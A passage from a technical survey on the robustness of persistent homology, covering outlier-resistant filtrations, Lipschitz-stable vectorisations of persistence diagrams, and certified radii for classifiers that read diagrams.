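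No theorem can bound how far the data move by how far the diagram moves, because very different data can have the same diagram. For example, 101 points can lie one unit apart in a straight line, or in the same line bent into a right angle at its middle point. In both cases H0 has a hundred finite bars from 0 to 1 and one infinite bar, and no loop or cavity appears at any scale, so the Vietoris–Rips diagrams are identical in every dimension. But the ends of the straight line are 100 units apart and the ends of the bent line are about 70.7 units apart, so the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the two sets is at least 14.6. Longer lines make this distance arbitrarily large.

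The diagram also doesn't depend on how often a point occurs. Skraba and Turner note that repeating points already in a cloud leaves its persistent homology unchanged. For example, a thousand measurements at one corner of the square and one at each of the others give the same diagram as the four corners alone. A classifier whose only input is the diagram must give both datasets the same label, even if the correct labels differ.

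## Choosing a filtration for noisy or partly corrupted data

The Hausdorff bound for point clouds works well when every point moves a little. But often most points are accurate and a few are badly wrong, because a sensor failed or an attacker inserted them. The bound is then at least as large as the distance to the worst outlier, and the diagram can change a lot, as when a point at the centre of the square removes its loop.

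The sup-norm theorem holds for many functions besides the distance to the nearest data point, so the usual remedy is to choose a function that a few outliers can't change much.

### Averaging over neighbours

The best-known choice is the distance-to-measure (DTM), which averages over the k nearest data points:

$$\delta_k(y) = \Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k \|y-X_{(j)}\|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where X_(j) is the j-th nearest point to y. Suppose 100 points lie on a circle of radius 1 and one outlier lies at the centre. The distance from the centre to the nearest point falls from 1 to 0. With k = 10, the DTM there falls only from 1 to √0.9, or about 0.95. Ten outliers at the centre would bring it down to 0.

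An outlier at a large distance D from the data also lowers the DTM at its own position by about D/(2k), which grows without limit as D increases. Mahato and Dhar (2026), in *Topological Learning under Sparsity through Huberized Distance Functionals*, replace the squared average with one in which large deviations count linearly. If a share α of the data is bad, their function changes by at most a constant times α/(1 − α), wherever in a bounded region the outliers lie. But the outliers are still vertices of the filtration, so their bound for the diagram adds a multiple of the Hausdorff distance between the clean and contaminated data, and one distant outlier can make that bound too large to be useful.

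### Giving outliers less weight

*Robust Persistence Diagrams using Reproducing Kernels* (Vishwanath, Kuriki and colleagues, 2020) builds the filtration from density instead of distance. A kernel density estimate places a bump K_σ of width σ on each data point and averages the bumps. The filtration starts where the density is highest and then lowers the threshold.

The ordinary estimate is the function with the smallest mean squared distance to the bumps, in a function space where the inner product of the bumps at x and y is K_σ(x, y). The robust version replaces the square with a loss ρ that grows more slowly:

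$$f_\rho = \arg\min_g \sum_i \rho\big(\|K_\sigma(\cdot,X_i)-g\|\big).$$

An iterative procedure finds it:

1. Start with weights w_i that add up to 1, and let f be the weighted sum of the bumps.
2. Compute each bump's distance from f, which is r_i = √(K_σ(X_i, X_i) + ‖f‖² − 2f(X_i)).
3. Make each new weight proportional to ρ′(r_i)/r_i, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and repeat until f settles.

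The distance r_i is largest where the density f(X_i) is lowest, so isolated points lose weight.

To measure sensitivity to one outlier, Vishwanath and colleagues adapt the influence function from robust statistics. They move a small share ε of the probability to a location x, which gives P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εδ_x, and define the persistence influence of x as

$$\Psi(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,d_B\big(D(P_\varepsilon),D(P)\big).$$

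An influence of 3 means that putting 1 percent of the data at x moves the diagram by about 0.03. In d dimensions, the influence for the ordinary density estimate f is at most σ^(−d/2)‖K_σ(·, x) − f‖. The bound for the robust estimate replaces f with that estimate and multiplies by a weight w(x), which averages 1 over the distribution and is small at outliers.

The improvement is limited. Vishwanath and colleagues normalise the bumps to height σ^(−d), so the ordinary bound never exceeds √2·σ^(−d), however extreme the outlier, and the robust version lowers a bound that was already finite. The robust version also loses its advantage as σ shrinks, because narrow bumps barely overlap, so all of them are about equally far from the average and get nearly equal weights. They prove that the robust diagram then approaches the diagram of the true density, including the noise.

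One experiment used samples from two circles with 200 uniform noise points added, equal to 20, 30 or 40 percent of the clean sample. Over 100 repetitions at each level, the robust H1 diagrams were closer to the clean sample's diagram than the ordinary ones were, most clearly at the higher noise levels.

They also clustered 150 noisy point clouds from six kinds of three-dimensional shape. They scored the results with the Rand index, the share of pairs that the clustering correctly puts together or apart. With H0 and 1-Wasserstein distances, the robust diagrams scored 95.3 percent, against 78.5 percent for vectors made from ordinary distance-based diagrams. A random grouping into six equal clusters would score about 73 percent, so 78.5 percent is poor. However, the two methods also represent the diagrams differently, so the filtration alone may not explain the gap. With H2 and 2-Wasserstein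 distances, the robust diagrams scored lower than the vectors, 73.9 against 77.1 percent.

### Taking the median over blocks

Vishwanath, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Topological Inference in the Presence of Outliers*, allow an adversary to inspect the clean data and place m of the n points anywhere. Their median-of-means distance takes three steps:

1. Split the n points into Q separate blocks S_1, …, S_Q of equal size.
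2. For a location y, find the distance to the nearest point in each block.
3. Take the median of the Q distances.

$$d_{n,Q}(y) = \operatorname{median}_{q}\Big(\min_{x\in S_q}\|x-y\|\Big).$$

Each outlier belongs to one block, so m outliers can spoil at most m blocks. If the number of blocks Q is greater than 2m, more than half of the blocks are clean. At every location, the median then lies between the smallest and largest distances to the clean blocks, although the adversary can still shift it within that range.

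For example, take 100 points on a circle of radius 1 and five outliers at its centre, and split them into 15 blocks of seven. The distance from the centre to the nearest point is 0 in at most five blocks and 1 in at least ten, so the median is 1 and the hole stays open. The disadvantage is that small blocks make distances on the circle itself less accurate. A location on the circle is at most about 0.03 from the nearest of 100 evenly spaced points, but it can be 0.45 from the nearest of seven.

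The guarantee assumes that a ball of radius r around any point of the true shape has probability at least min(1, ar^b), where b is roughly the shape's dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, the diagram of d_{n,Q} is then within bottleneck distance

$$\Big[\frac{Q}{an}\Big(\log\frac{n}{Q}+\frac{4}{Q-2m}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\Big]^{1/b}$$

of the true shape's diagram, provided δ ≤ e^(−(1+b)Q). The bound depends on the number of outliers and not on where they are. The price is a smaller effective sample, n/Q instead of n. If 10 percent of the points are outliers, Q must exceed n/5, so each block has fewer than five points however much data one collects, and the bound does not shrink to zero. The convergence result requires the number of outliers to grow more slowly than n.

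The same argument bounds the effect of an attack on a particular dataset. Let Q be odd and let h = (Q + 1)/2, so the median is the h-th smallest block distance. If an attacker replaces m points and the blocks otherwise stay the same, the new median at each location lies between the old (h − m)-th and (h + m)-th smallest distances. By the sup-norm theorem, the diagram moves by at most the largest change in the median over all locations.

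Computing sublevel sets of d_{n,Q} requires a grid, which is impractical in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a grid with 20 cells along each axis would have about 10^130 cells. Vishwanath and colleagues therefore also use d_{n,Q} to delay the balls in an ordinary filtration. The ball around X_i appears at scale d_{n,Q}(X_i) and grows from there, so outliers far from the clean data enter late. In their test on two linked circles in 100 dimensions with 12.5 percent outliers, the diagram showed both loops.

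In one test, they converted a "6" from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into about 1,100 points, with more points in brighter pixels. An adversary then altered 10 percent of the image to make it an "8". For this budget of 110 points, they set Q = 1 + 2 × 110 = 221. The ordinary diagram gained a second loop, while the median-based one recovered the main features of the "6", apart from a change of scale.

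The theorem does not explain this success. The altered cloud had about 1,300 points, which suggests about 200 outliers, so Q is smaller than 2m. Even with 110 outliers, Q − 2m is only 1, so the bound for b = 2 is over 120 pixels on an image 28 pixels wide. With about 200 outliers, a random split would leave only around 40 percent of the blocks clean. The method probably worked because the new points lay along a whole stroke, so at any one location most blocks had no outlier nearby.

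A simpler test agrees better with the theory. It used 500 points on a circle, with outliers packed around the centre, and Q = 100 blocks. The median-based diagram stayed stable with up to 50 outliers and deteriorated sharply between 50 and 80. Random splitting puts some outliers in the same block, so about 69 are needed to contaminate half of the blocks. The kernel method from 2020 did badly in this test because outliers that sit close together create a region of high density and so keep their weight.

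When m is unknown, Vishwanath and colleagues try several guesses and keep the smallest one whose diagram agrees, within the error bound, with the diagrams for all larger guesses. In 30 trials with 50 to 150 outliers, this method consistently chose a value at least as large as the true m. A faster heuristic, based on how much reshuffling the blocks changes the diagram, tended to underestimate m, which is the more dangerous error.

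### Evidence from noisy images

In *Noise robustness of persistent homology on greyscale images, across filtrations and signatures*, Turkeš, Nys and colleagues (2021) compared six filtrations on 1,000 MNIST images. They trained support vector machine classifiers on 70 percent of the clean images and tested them on altered versions of the rest. The table lists the alterations that cut accuracy by at least 35 percent for at least one representation of the H0 or H1 diagram.

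| Filtration | What it records about a feature | Changes that cut accuracy sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | presence only | salt-and-pepper, shot noise |
| Greyscale | brightness | brightness, contrast, Gaussian, salt-and-pepper, shot noise |
| Density | number of dark pixels nearby | salt-and-pepper, shot noise |
| Radial | distance from a corner | rotation, shift, stretching, salt-and-pepper, shot noise |
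| Vietoris–Rips | size | stretching, brightness, salt-and-pepper, shot noise |
| DTM | size, averaged over neighbours | stretching, brightness, salt-and-pepper, shot noise |

Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and shot noise makes the non-white pixels fluctuate. No filtration was robust to either, but the averaging in the distance-to-measure (DTM) filtration did reduce the effect. With 5 percent salt-and-pepper noise, H0 diagrams moved by an average of 7.72 in 2-Wasserstein distance under Vietoris–Rips and 4.00 under DTM. Under mild Gaussian noise, they moved more under DTM (0.81) than under Vietoris–Rips (0.50).

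The size of the change in the filtration function poorly predicted the size of the change in the diagram. Rotating an image by 90 degrees changed the greyscale function by 2,708 and its H0 diagram by 0.04. The stronger Gaussian noise changed the function by 413 and the diagram by 92.

Turkeš and colleagues also compared diagrams with two vector forms, persistence landscapes and persistence images. A single feature of persistence l adds on the order of l² to the squared distance between diagrams, l³ to that between landscapes, and l⁴ to that between their version of persistence images. The vector forms therefore suppress short-lived noise but exaggerate long-lived noise, such as a stray black pixel on a white background. With the Vietoris–Rips filtration, 5 percent salt-and-pepper noise moved H0 diagrams about 4 times as far as the milder shot noise did, and landscapes about 17 times as far.

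Classifiers that used raw pixels lost no accuracy under Gaussian, salt-and-pepper or shot noise, but did much worse on rotated and shifted images. Switching to persistent homology often made the classifier less robust to random pixel noise.

A trained network can also estimate topology directly. Peek, Skerritt and Chalup (2025), in *Noise-Robust Topology Estimation of 2D Image Data via Neural Networks*, compared a network with persistent homology at counting the components and holes of a clean black-and-white image from a damaged copy. They tested both on synthetic Voronoi patterns, simulated porous materials (DeePore) and electron microscope images of cells (CEM500K), each without noise and at four noise levels.

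For persistent homology, Peek and colleagues used each pixel's signed distance to the nearest pixel of the opposite colour as the filtration function. They tuned the rule that decides which features to count, trying 15,625 settings for each combination of dataset, noise level and dimension. They trained the network, a ConvNeXt image model, on all noise levels together. The table gives the average error in the count, using the network most recently trained on each dataset.

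| Images | Count | Homology, clean | Network, clean | Homology, noisiest | Network, noisiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voronoi | components | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Voronoi | holes | 0.00 | 0.10 | 11.92 | 0.90 |
| DeePore | components | 1.39 | 1.25 | 11.90 | 5.91 |
| DeePore | holes | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| CEM500K | components | 0.99 | 0.59 | 8.61 | 2.62 |
| CEM500K | holes | 0.03 | 0.16 | 1.75 | 0.45 |

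Persistent homology did better than the networks on four of the six clean counts, and on DeePore components at the second and third noise levels. These results don't support Peek and colleagues' claim that the networks "consistently outperformed" it. The network's advantage at high noise also depended on having seen similar images. After training only on Voronoi patterns, it miscounted the holes in clean DeePore images by 17.9 on average. The comparison did not include DTM or the median-based distance, so it doesn't show how a network would compare with a filtration designed for outliers.

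### Matching the filtration to the perturbation

If every point has a small error, a Vietoris–Rips or alpha filtration is the natural choice, and a robust alternative mostly adds blur. If up to m points could be anywhere, the median-based distance is better, with the number of blocks Q well above 2m. Q = 3m is safer than 2m + 1 because it allows for some unrepresentative clean blocks. Each block must still have enough points to trace the smallest loop that matters. If it doesn't, one needs more data or a smaller m. The kernel method suits scattered background noise in two or three dimensions, but not outliers that an attacker can cluster.

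Robustness to deleted points requires a different check. *Robustness of Persistent Topological Features and Minimum Homological Cuts* (2026) defines a feature as k-adversarially robust if it survives the removal of any k data points. A loop that depends on one point to close a gap is not robust even at k = 1.

For images, Turkeš and colleagues suggest looking for a property of features that differs between classes but stays the same under the expected noise. Brightness is a bad choice if the lighting varies. Position can separate a "6" from a "9", but only if the digits stay upright and in place. To test a filtration before using it, one can add the expected noise to some clean examples and measure how far their diagrams move, then compare this to the distances between diagrams from different classes. If the two are similar, the noise can cause misclassification even when a stability theorem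 holds.

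## Turning diagrams into vectors without losing the bound

Most classifiers take a fixed-length list of numbers, but a persistence diagram has a varying number of points in no particular order. A vectorisation turns the diagram into a vector or a function. The bound on the diagram carries over to the result if the vectorisation has a known Lipschitz constant, but many natural vectorisations have none.

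Suppose noise adds 1,000 points of persistence 0.01 to an empty diagram. Each point lies 0.005 from the diagonal, so the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams is 0.005. Total persistence, a very simple vectorisation that sums all the persistences, rises from 0 to 10, which is 2,000 times the bottleneck distance. With a million such points it would rise to 10,000, but the bottleneck distance would still be 0.005. Total persistence therefore has no Lipschitz constant for the bottleneck distance. However, it never changes by more than twice the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 for the original 1,000 points.

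### Why sums need the 1-Wasserstein distance

Total persistence is an example of a linear vectorisation, which assigns a vector φ(x) to each point x of the diagram and adds the vectors up:

$$\Phi(D) = \sum_{x\in D} \varphi(x).$$

Suppose φ is zero on the diagonal and has Lipschitz constant C. If we match the points of D and D′ as cheaply as possible and add up the changes, we get

$$\|\Phi(D)-\Phi(D')\| \le \sum_{(x,y)} \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\| \le C\,W_1(D,D').$$

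If φ were not zero on the diagonal, adding a point with almost no persistence would change the sum by a fixed amount while moving the diagram only a tiny distance.

No such bound holds for the p-Wasserstein distance with p > 1. A diagram with N copies of one point x with persistence l is at distance N^{1/p} · l/2 from the empty diagram, but Φ changes by N‖φ(x)‖. The ratio of the change in Φ to the distance grows like N^{1−1/p} unless φ(x) = 0. Agerberg and colleagues therefore say that linear vectorisations into L₂ spaces can be stable only for W₁. If no diagram has more than n points, a constant exists for the bottleneck distance, but it can be as large as 2nC.

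### Persistence landscapes

Peter Bubenik's persistence landscapes, from 2015, sort instead of adding. Each point (b, d) becomes a tent-shaped function whose height is half the point's persistence, and the k-th landscape function records the k-th highest tent at each scale t:

$$\Lambda_{(b,d)}(t) = \max\{0,\ \min(t-b,\ d-t)\}, \qquad \lambda_k(t) = k\text{-th largest of } \{\Lambda_x(t) : x\in D\}.$$

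Here are some values for the diagram with points (0, 6), (3, 7) and (4, 5).

| t | Tent of (0, 6) | Tent of (3, 7) | Tent of (4, 5) | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the sup-norm, which takes the largest difference over all k and t, the landscape has Lipschitz constant 1 for the bottleneck distance. Suppose a matching moves each point's birth and death by at most ε. Each point's tent then changes by at most ε at every t, and a point matched to the diagonal loses a tent no higher than ε. Every tent height at t therefore changes by at most ε, and so does the k-th largest. The 1,000 short-lived points give a landscape that never rises above 0.005.

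The result fails for norms that integrate over t. Fanning and Aktas (2026) prove this in *On the Spectral Synthesis of Lipschitz Vectorizations of Persistence Diagrams* with a single long bar. If the bar from 0 to 100 shifts by 0.01, the two tents differ by 0.01 along almost their whole length. The sup-norm of the difference is 0.01, but its L¹ norm, the area between the tents, is about 1. The ratio of the L¹ norm to the sup-norm grows without limit as the bar gets longer.

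In practice, the range of scales is usually limited. If all births and deaths lie between 0 and L, the sorting argument bounds the L^p distance between landscapes by L^{1/p} times the p-Wasserstein distance between diagrams. The integral norms are then stable, but the constant depends on the units of the filtration. A similar factor appears when a classifier compares sampled landscapes by Euclidean distance. With K landscape functions sampled at m scales each, that distance can be up to √(Km) times the sup-norm distance.

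### Persistence images

Persistence images, which Henry Adams and others introduced in 2017, are linear. Liang, Turkeš and colleagues (2023), in *Pull-back Geometry of Persistent Homology Encodings*, describe the construction. Each point (b, d) becomes (b, l), where l = d − b is its persistence. It receives a weight α(b, l) and spreads out into a bump g, usually a Gaussian of some width σ. The sum of the bumps is a surface

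$$\psi(z) = \sum_{(b,l)} \alpha(b,l)\, g_{(b,l)}(z),$$

and each pixel of the image is the integral of ψ over a small square.

Suppose that the weight is zero when l = 0, never exceeds M and has slope at most G. Moving a point's birth and death by at most ε can change its persistence by 2ε, so the point moves by up to √5·ε in the (b, l) plane. This changes its weight by at most √5·Gε. Sliding a Gaussian of width σ by a distance δ changes it by at most √(2/π)·δ/σ in the L¹ norm. Adding the two effects and summing over the matched points gives

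$$\|I(D)-I(D')\|_1 \le \Big(\sqrt5\,G + \sqrt{\tfrac{10}{\pi}}\,\frac{M}{\sigma}\Big)\,W_1(D,D').$$

If the weight rises linearly from 0 to 1 as persistence goes from 0 to 1, and σ = 0.1, the constant is about 20. Halving σ raises it to about 38, so a sharper image has a weaker guarantee. If the weight is the same for every point, no such constant exists, because a point just off the diagonal counts as much as any other.

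Liang and colleagues say that there is no canonical way to choose the resolution, the bump and the weight. They suggest differentiating the image with respect to the data and measuring how much it changes under a particular perturbation, such as a shift or a stretch. This describes typical sensitivity on a given dataset, whereas a Lipschitz constant bounds the worst case.

### Learned layers

PersLay, a neural network layer that Mathieu Carrière and others published in 2020, learns the vectorisation along with the rest of the network. It computes

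$$\mathrm{PersLay}(D) = \operatorname{op}\,\{\,w(x)\,\varphi(x) : x\in D\,\},$$

where w is a weight, φ maps a point to a vector, and op is an operation that ignores order, such as the sum, the maximum or the k-th largest value in each coordinate. Sampled landscapes and persistence images are both special cases. Landscapes use tents, equal weights and the k-th largest value, while images use Gaussians and a sum.

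The operation determines which distance the bound uses. Let C be the Lipschitz constant of w(x)φ(x), and suppose this product is nonnegative and zero on the diagonal. With a sum, the layer is C-Lipschitz in W₁. With the maximum or the k-th largest value, each output is C-Lipschitz in the bottleneck distance, by the same argument as for landscapes. The minimum may have no such bound, because adding one point near the diagonal can reduce it to almost zero.

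Ordinary training enforces neither condition, since it can make C very large and need not make the product vanish on the diagonal. In Agerberg and colleagues' version, a small network turns each point into 25 numbers, and the layer keeps the five largest values of each number across the diagram's points. The design does not force a point on the diagonal to contribute zero. Agerberg and colleagues point out that adding points near the diagonal can produce diagrams arbitrarily close to any given one, and suggest that this may make such networks particularly fragile.

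PLLay is a learned layer built on landscapes. It averages the first few landscape functions with learned positive weights ω_k, samples the average at scales t_1, …, t_m, and passes the samples to a trainable function g:

$$S(D) = g\big(\bar\lambda(t_1),\dots,\bar\lambda(t_m)\big), \qquad \bar\lambda(t) = \frac{\sum_k \omega_k\lambda_k(t)}{\sum_k \omega_k}.$$

An average cannot change by more than the largest change in its terms, so

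$$|S(D)-S(D')| \le L_g\, d_B(D,D'),$$

where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g in the sup-norm. If one knows only the constant for Euclidean distance, the bound gains a factor of √m. The weights ω_k are harmless whatever values they take, so only g needs controlling during training.

### Stable ranks

A stable rank counts how many points are left in a diagram after the best possible simplification within a given budget. For a budget t, it is

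$$\widehat{\mathrm{rank}}_p(D)(t) = \min\{\,|D'| : W_p(D,D') \le t\,\},$$

where |D′| is the number of points in D′. Agerberg and colleagues use the p-norm version of W_p, and restrict the definition to points with finite death. The cheapest simplification removes the least persistent points first. If the persistences in increasing order are l_1 ≤ … ≤ l_m, removing the first j points costs

$$t_j = 2^{(1-p)/p}\,\|(l_1,\dots,l_j)\|_p.$$

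The vector lists these values from largest to smallest, followed by zeros. For the points (0, 6), (3, 7) and (4, 5), the persistences are 6, 4 and 1.

| p | Cost of removing 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 11 | (11, 5, 1, 0, …) |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.92 | 5.15 | (5.15, 2.92, 0.71, 0, …) |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | (3, 2, 0.5, 0, …) |

The map from diagrams to vectors is Lipschitz with constant 1 from W_p to the sup-norm, for every p from 1 to ∞. If D and D′ are δ apart, the triangle inequality puts any simplification within t of D within t + δ of D′. The distance needed to reach a given number of points is therefore at most δ greater from D′ than from D, and vice versa. Stable ranks avoid the restriction to W₁ because they are not linear.

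This version ignores where a feature occurs, so the points (0, 6) and (100, 106) have the same stable rank. To recover some of this information, Agerberg and colleagues first apply an increasing function F to the births and deaths, so that the same persistence can count for more at some scales than at others. The network can learn F, and the constant becomes K, the Lipschitz constant of F.

The layer after the stable rank must also preserve the bound in the sup-norm. For the 1,000 short-lived points and p = ∞, the stable rank has 1,000 entries of 0.005 each. An ordinary neuron that adds them with weights of 1 outputs 5, so small entries again add up to a large output. To prevent this, the Stable Rank Network follows the stable rank with layers that have Lipschitz constant 1 in the sup-norm.

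| Method | Distance between diagrams | Norm of the output | Constant | Change from 1,000 points of persistence 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape | bottleneck | sup | 1 | 0.005 |
| Landscape, scales from 0 to L | W₁ | L¹ | L | 0.025 |
| Persistence image | W₁ | L¹ | √5·G + √(10/π)·M/σ | 10, if the weight is the persistence |
| PersLay with a sum | W₁ | the norm used for C | C | at most 5C |
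| PersLay with k-th largest | bottleneck | sup | C | at most 0.005C |
| PLLay | bottleneck | absolute value | L_g | at most 0.005L_g |
| Stable rank, p = ∞ | bottleneck | sup | K | at most 0.005K |
| Stable rank, p = 1 | W₁, p-norm version | sup | K | at most 10K |

A small value in the last column can be a disadvantage. If one class of data really has many more small features than another, a method based on the bottleneck distance will barely detect the difference. Skraba and Turner report that the 2-Wasserstein distance has been much more effective than the bottleneck distance in applications.

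### The present classification

Fanning and Aktas mainly study whether combinations of simple functions can approximate the vectorisations in the literature, but they also sort these vectorisations by whether they are Lipschitz for W₁. They measure the gap between matched points as the change in birth plus the change in death. Their W₁ is therefore between one and two times the version that uses the larger of the two changes, so a Lipschitz constant for their W₁ can double when converted to that version.

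| Vectorisation | Norm | Lipschitz for W₁? | Constant, or reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betti curve: number of bars alive at each scale | L¹ | yes | 1 |
| Landscape | sup | yes | 1 |
| Landscape | L^p, p < ∞ | no | long bars |
| Lifespan curve: total persistence of the bars alive at each scale | any L^p | no | long bars |
| Persistence image | Euclidean | for suitable weights | depends on weight and width |
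| PersLay | Euclidean | for suitable w and φ | depends on training |
| Persistence statistics: 38 summary numbers | Euclidean | no | one of them counts the bars |
| Persistent entropy: how evenly persistence is spread over the bars | absolute value | no | short bars have too much effect |
| Persistence codebooks and ATOL: summaries around learned centres | Euclidean | no | points near the diagonal still count |
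| Sliced Wasserstein kernel | kernel's own norm | no | a small change δ can move the output by about √δ |

In their tables, Fanning and Aktas give persistence images and PersLay unqualified ticks. But a tick for a family of vectorisations covers only its Lipschitz members, and a version with an arbitrary weight or a trained layer may not be Lipschitz.

Stability in W₁ may not give a useful bound in the bottleneck distance either. The Betti curve is stable in W₁, but the 1,000 short bars change it by 10 in the L¹ norm while barely changing the diagram in the bottleneck distance. The guarantee for the landscape is stronger because its sup-norm change is bounded by the bottleneck distance, which is never larger than W₁.

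Some of these failures are much worse than others. Landscapes in the L^p norms become Lipschitz if the scales are bounded. For persistent entropy, the change relative to a new bar's length grows without bound as the bar shrinks, but slowly. Next to a bar of length 1, a new bar of length 0.001 changes the entropy by about 8 times its own length, and a bar of length 0.000001 by about 15 times. The number of bars is the worst of the three, because it changes by 1 however short the new bar is.

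### Keeping different diagrams apart

All these constants are upper bounds, so even a useless vectorisation that sends every diagram to zero satisfies them. Classification also requires a lower bound on the distance between the vectors of diagrams from different classes.

*Geometric embeddings of spaces of persistence diagrams with explicit distortions* (Mitra and Virk, 2024) lists the known results on how well vectorisations can preserve the bottleneck distance. Even for diagrams with at most n points, no map into a finite-dimensional Euclidean space preserves all distances up to constant factors, though a map into Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional version of Euclidean space, can. If the number of points is unlimited, no map into Hilbert space preserves even the rough pattern of large distances. *The Space of Persistence Diagrams on n Points Coarsely Embeds into Hilbert Space* (2019)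 showed that this rough pattern can be preserved for n points, but gave no explicit map.

Mitra and Virk construct one from landmarks. They choose a scale R and place landmarks on a grid in the birth–death plane, with one more landmark for the diagonal. For diagrams with a single point, each landmark p gives one coordinate,

$$\varphi_{R,p}(x) = \max\{\tfrac{3R}{2} - d_B(p,x),\ 0\},$$

which is largest at the landmark and zero beyond distance 3R/2. The grid is arranged so that at most four coordinates are nonzero for any x and at least one is R/8 or more. For diagrams with n points, the landmarks are themselves n-point diagrams whose points all lie on the grid or the diagonal. Up to 4^n coordinates can then be nonzero at once.

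Both bounds follow from counting nonzero coordinates. For two diagrams A and B, at most 2 · 4^n coordinates are nonzero for A or B, and each changes by at most d_B(A, B). The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √(2 · 4^n) = 2^{n+1/2}. If A and B are at least 3R apart, no landmark is close enough to both to give them a shared nonzero coordinate, so their vectors are at least √2·R/8 apart. Dividing the map by 2^{n+1/2} gives it Lipschitz constant 1 and reduces this guaranteed distance to R/2^{n+3}.

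For ten-point diagrams exactly 3R apart, the vectors are guaranteed to preserve only 1/24,576 of the original distance. The number of coordinates is also impractical, since 50 single-point landmarks and n = 10 give about 63 billion landmark diagrams at one scale. Mitra and Virk combine several scales, so that a small R covers close pairs and a large R gives a better bound for distant pairs.

Mitra and Virk prove that no finite set of landmarks can distinguish all diagrams, because uncountably many diagrams share the same vector of distances to the landmarks. For example, if two points have the same very small persistence but different births, and both are far from the landmarks' own points, the optimal matching sends each to the diagonal, so their births don't affect the distances. A lower bound of this kind can therefore hold only above some minimum distance.

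Majhi, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Persistence-Landmark Pipeline for Certified Point-Cloud and Graph Classification*, make the construction practical by going back to single-point landmarks and adding up the contributions of the diagram's points:

$$\Phi_R(A) = \Big(\sum_{a\in A} \varphi_{R,p}(a)\Big)_{p}.$$

With M landmarks at each of N scales, there are now only MN coordinates. The map is linear, and after rescaling it has constant n for the bottleneck distance. All diagrams must first be padded with diagonal points to the same size n, or a new point just off the diagonal would add almost 3R/2 to the diagonal landmark's coordinate. (Majhi and colleagues also credit persistence images with bottleneck stability, which again requires a limit on the number of points.)

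Adding up the contributions removes the automatic lower bound, because different sets of points can produce the same total. For example, let R = 1 and let the landmarks be (1, 10) and (21, 40). Diagram A has three points at distance 0.5 from the first landmark and two exactly on the second. Diagram B has two points exactly on the first landmark and three at distance 0.5 from the second. A point at distance 0.5 contributes 1 and a point on a landmark contributes 1.5, so both landmarks have a total of 3 in both diagrams. All other coordinates are zero, so the two vectors are identical at this scale, although the diagrams are more than 9 apart in bottleneck distance.

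Majhi and colleagues therefore add a coherence condition. At every scale R_k with 3R_k ≤ d_B(A, B), the two vectors must satisfy

$$\|\Phi_{R_k}(A)-\Phi_{R_k}(B)\|^2 \ge R_k^2/32.$$

If w_k is the weight of scale k, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, the rescaled vectors for all scales together are then at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\sqrt{\sum_{k:\,3R_k\le d_B(A,B)} w_k^2R_k^2}$$

apart. The condition comes close to assuming the result, since it requires a lower bound at each scale and the theorem adds these up. Checking it for a particular pair means computing both vectors, and at that point one can measure the distance between them directly.

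There is good evidence that the coherence condition holds in practice for ordinary data. Majhi and colleagues checked pairs of diagrams from different classes in four chemical datasets. All qualifying pairs met the condition in three of the datasets, and at least 99.7 percent did in the fourth. The combined lower bound held for every pair, because a shortfall at one scale can be made up at another. However, an attacker can look for the rare pairs that fail, so these percentages do not give a worst-case guarantee. The upper bound with constant n does not require the coherence condition.

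## Certifying the predictions of a classifier that reads diagrams

With a stable filtration and a stable vectorisation, the remaining step is to turn the vector into class scores. If this step also has a known Lipschitz constant, we can compute for each input how much the data can change without changing the prediction.

### The certified radius

Let K₁ be the Lipschitz constant of the step from data to diagram, K₂ that of the step from diagram to vector, and K₃ that of the step from vector to scores. If f(x) is the list of scores for an input x, then

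$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_\infty \le K\,d(x,x'), \qquad K = K_1K_2K_3.$$

Multiplying the steps' Lipschitz constants gives a valid constant K for the whole classifier only if each step's output is measured in the same distance as the next step's input. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image changes by up to ε, the H1 diagram moves by at most ε in bottleneck distance, so K is 1 if the later steps are stable ranks with p = ∞ and layers with constant 1. A persistence image needs the 1-Wasserstein distance instead, and summing over the image's 3,025 cells bounds that distance by 3,025ε. If the persistence image has a constant of 20, K is 60,500, even if the last step has constant 1.

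To turn K into a radius, let c be the correct class and let the margin M be its lead over the best of the other classes:

$$M = f(x)_c - \max_{i\ne c} f(x)_i.$$

A change of size ε lowers the score of c by at most Kε and raises any other score by at most Kε. The lead therefore shrinks by at most 2Kε, and the label stays correct whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{M}{2K}.$$

For example, if the correct class scores 3.1, the runner-up scores 1.9 and K = 1, the margin is 1.2 and the certified radius is 0.6. At a distance of exactly 0.6, both scores could reach 2.5 and tie.

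Agerberg and colleagues use this formula, but their paper misprints the inequality as ε ≥ M/2K, which would make the classifier in the example robust to every change larger than 0.6. A poster by Agerberg and colleagues gives the correct radius, M/2K.

Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't increase the radius, because K grows by the same factor. If the design fixes K, training can enlarge the radius only by separating the classes better. The formula also works without the correct label if M is the top-scoring class's lead over the runner-up. It then certifies that the prediction won't change, but the prediction may be wrong.

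### The Stable Rank Network

Agerberg and colleagues' Stable Rank Network starts from stable ranks, which for p = ∞ are half the persistences in decreasing order. The layers after that use an unusual neuron, which Bohang Zhang and others proposed in 2021:

$$u(x) = \max_j |x_j - w_j| + b.$$

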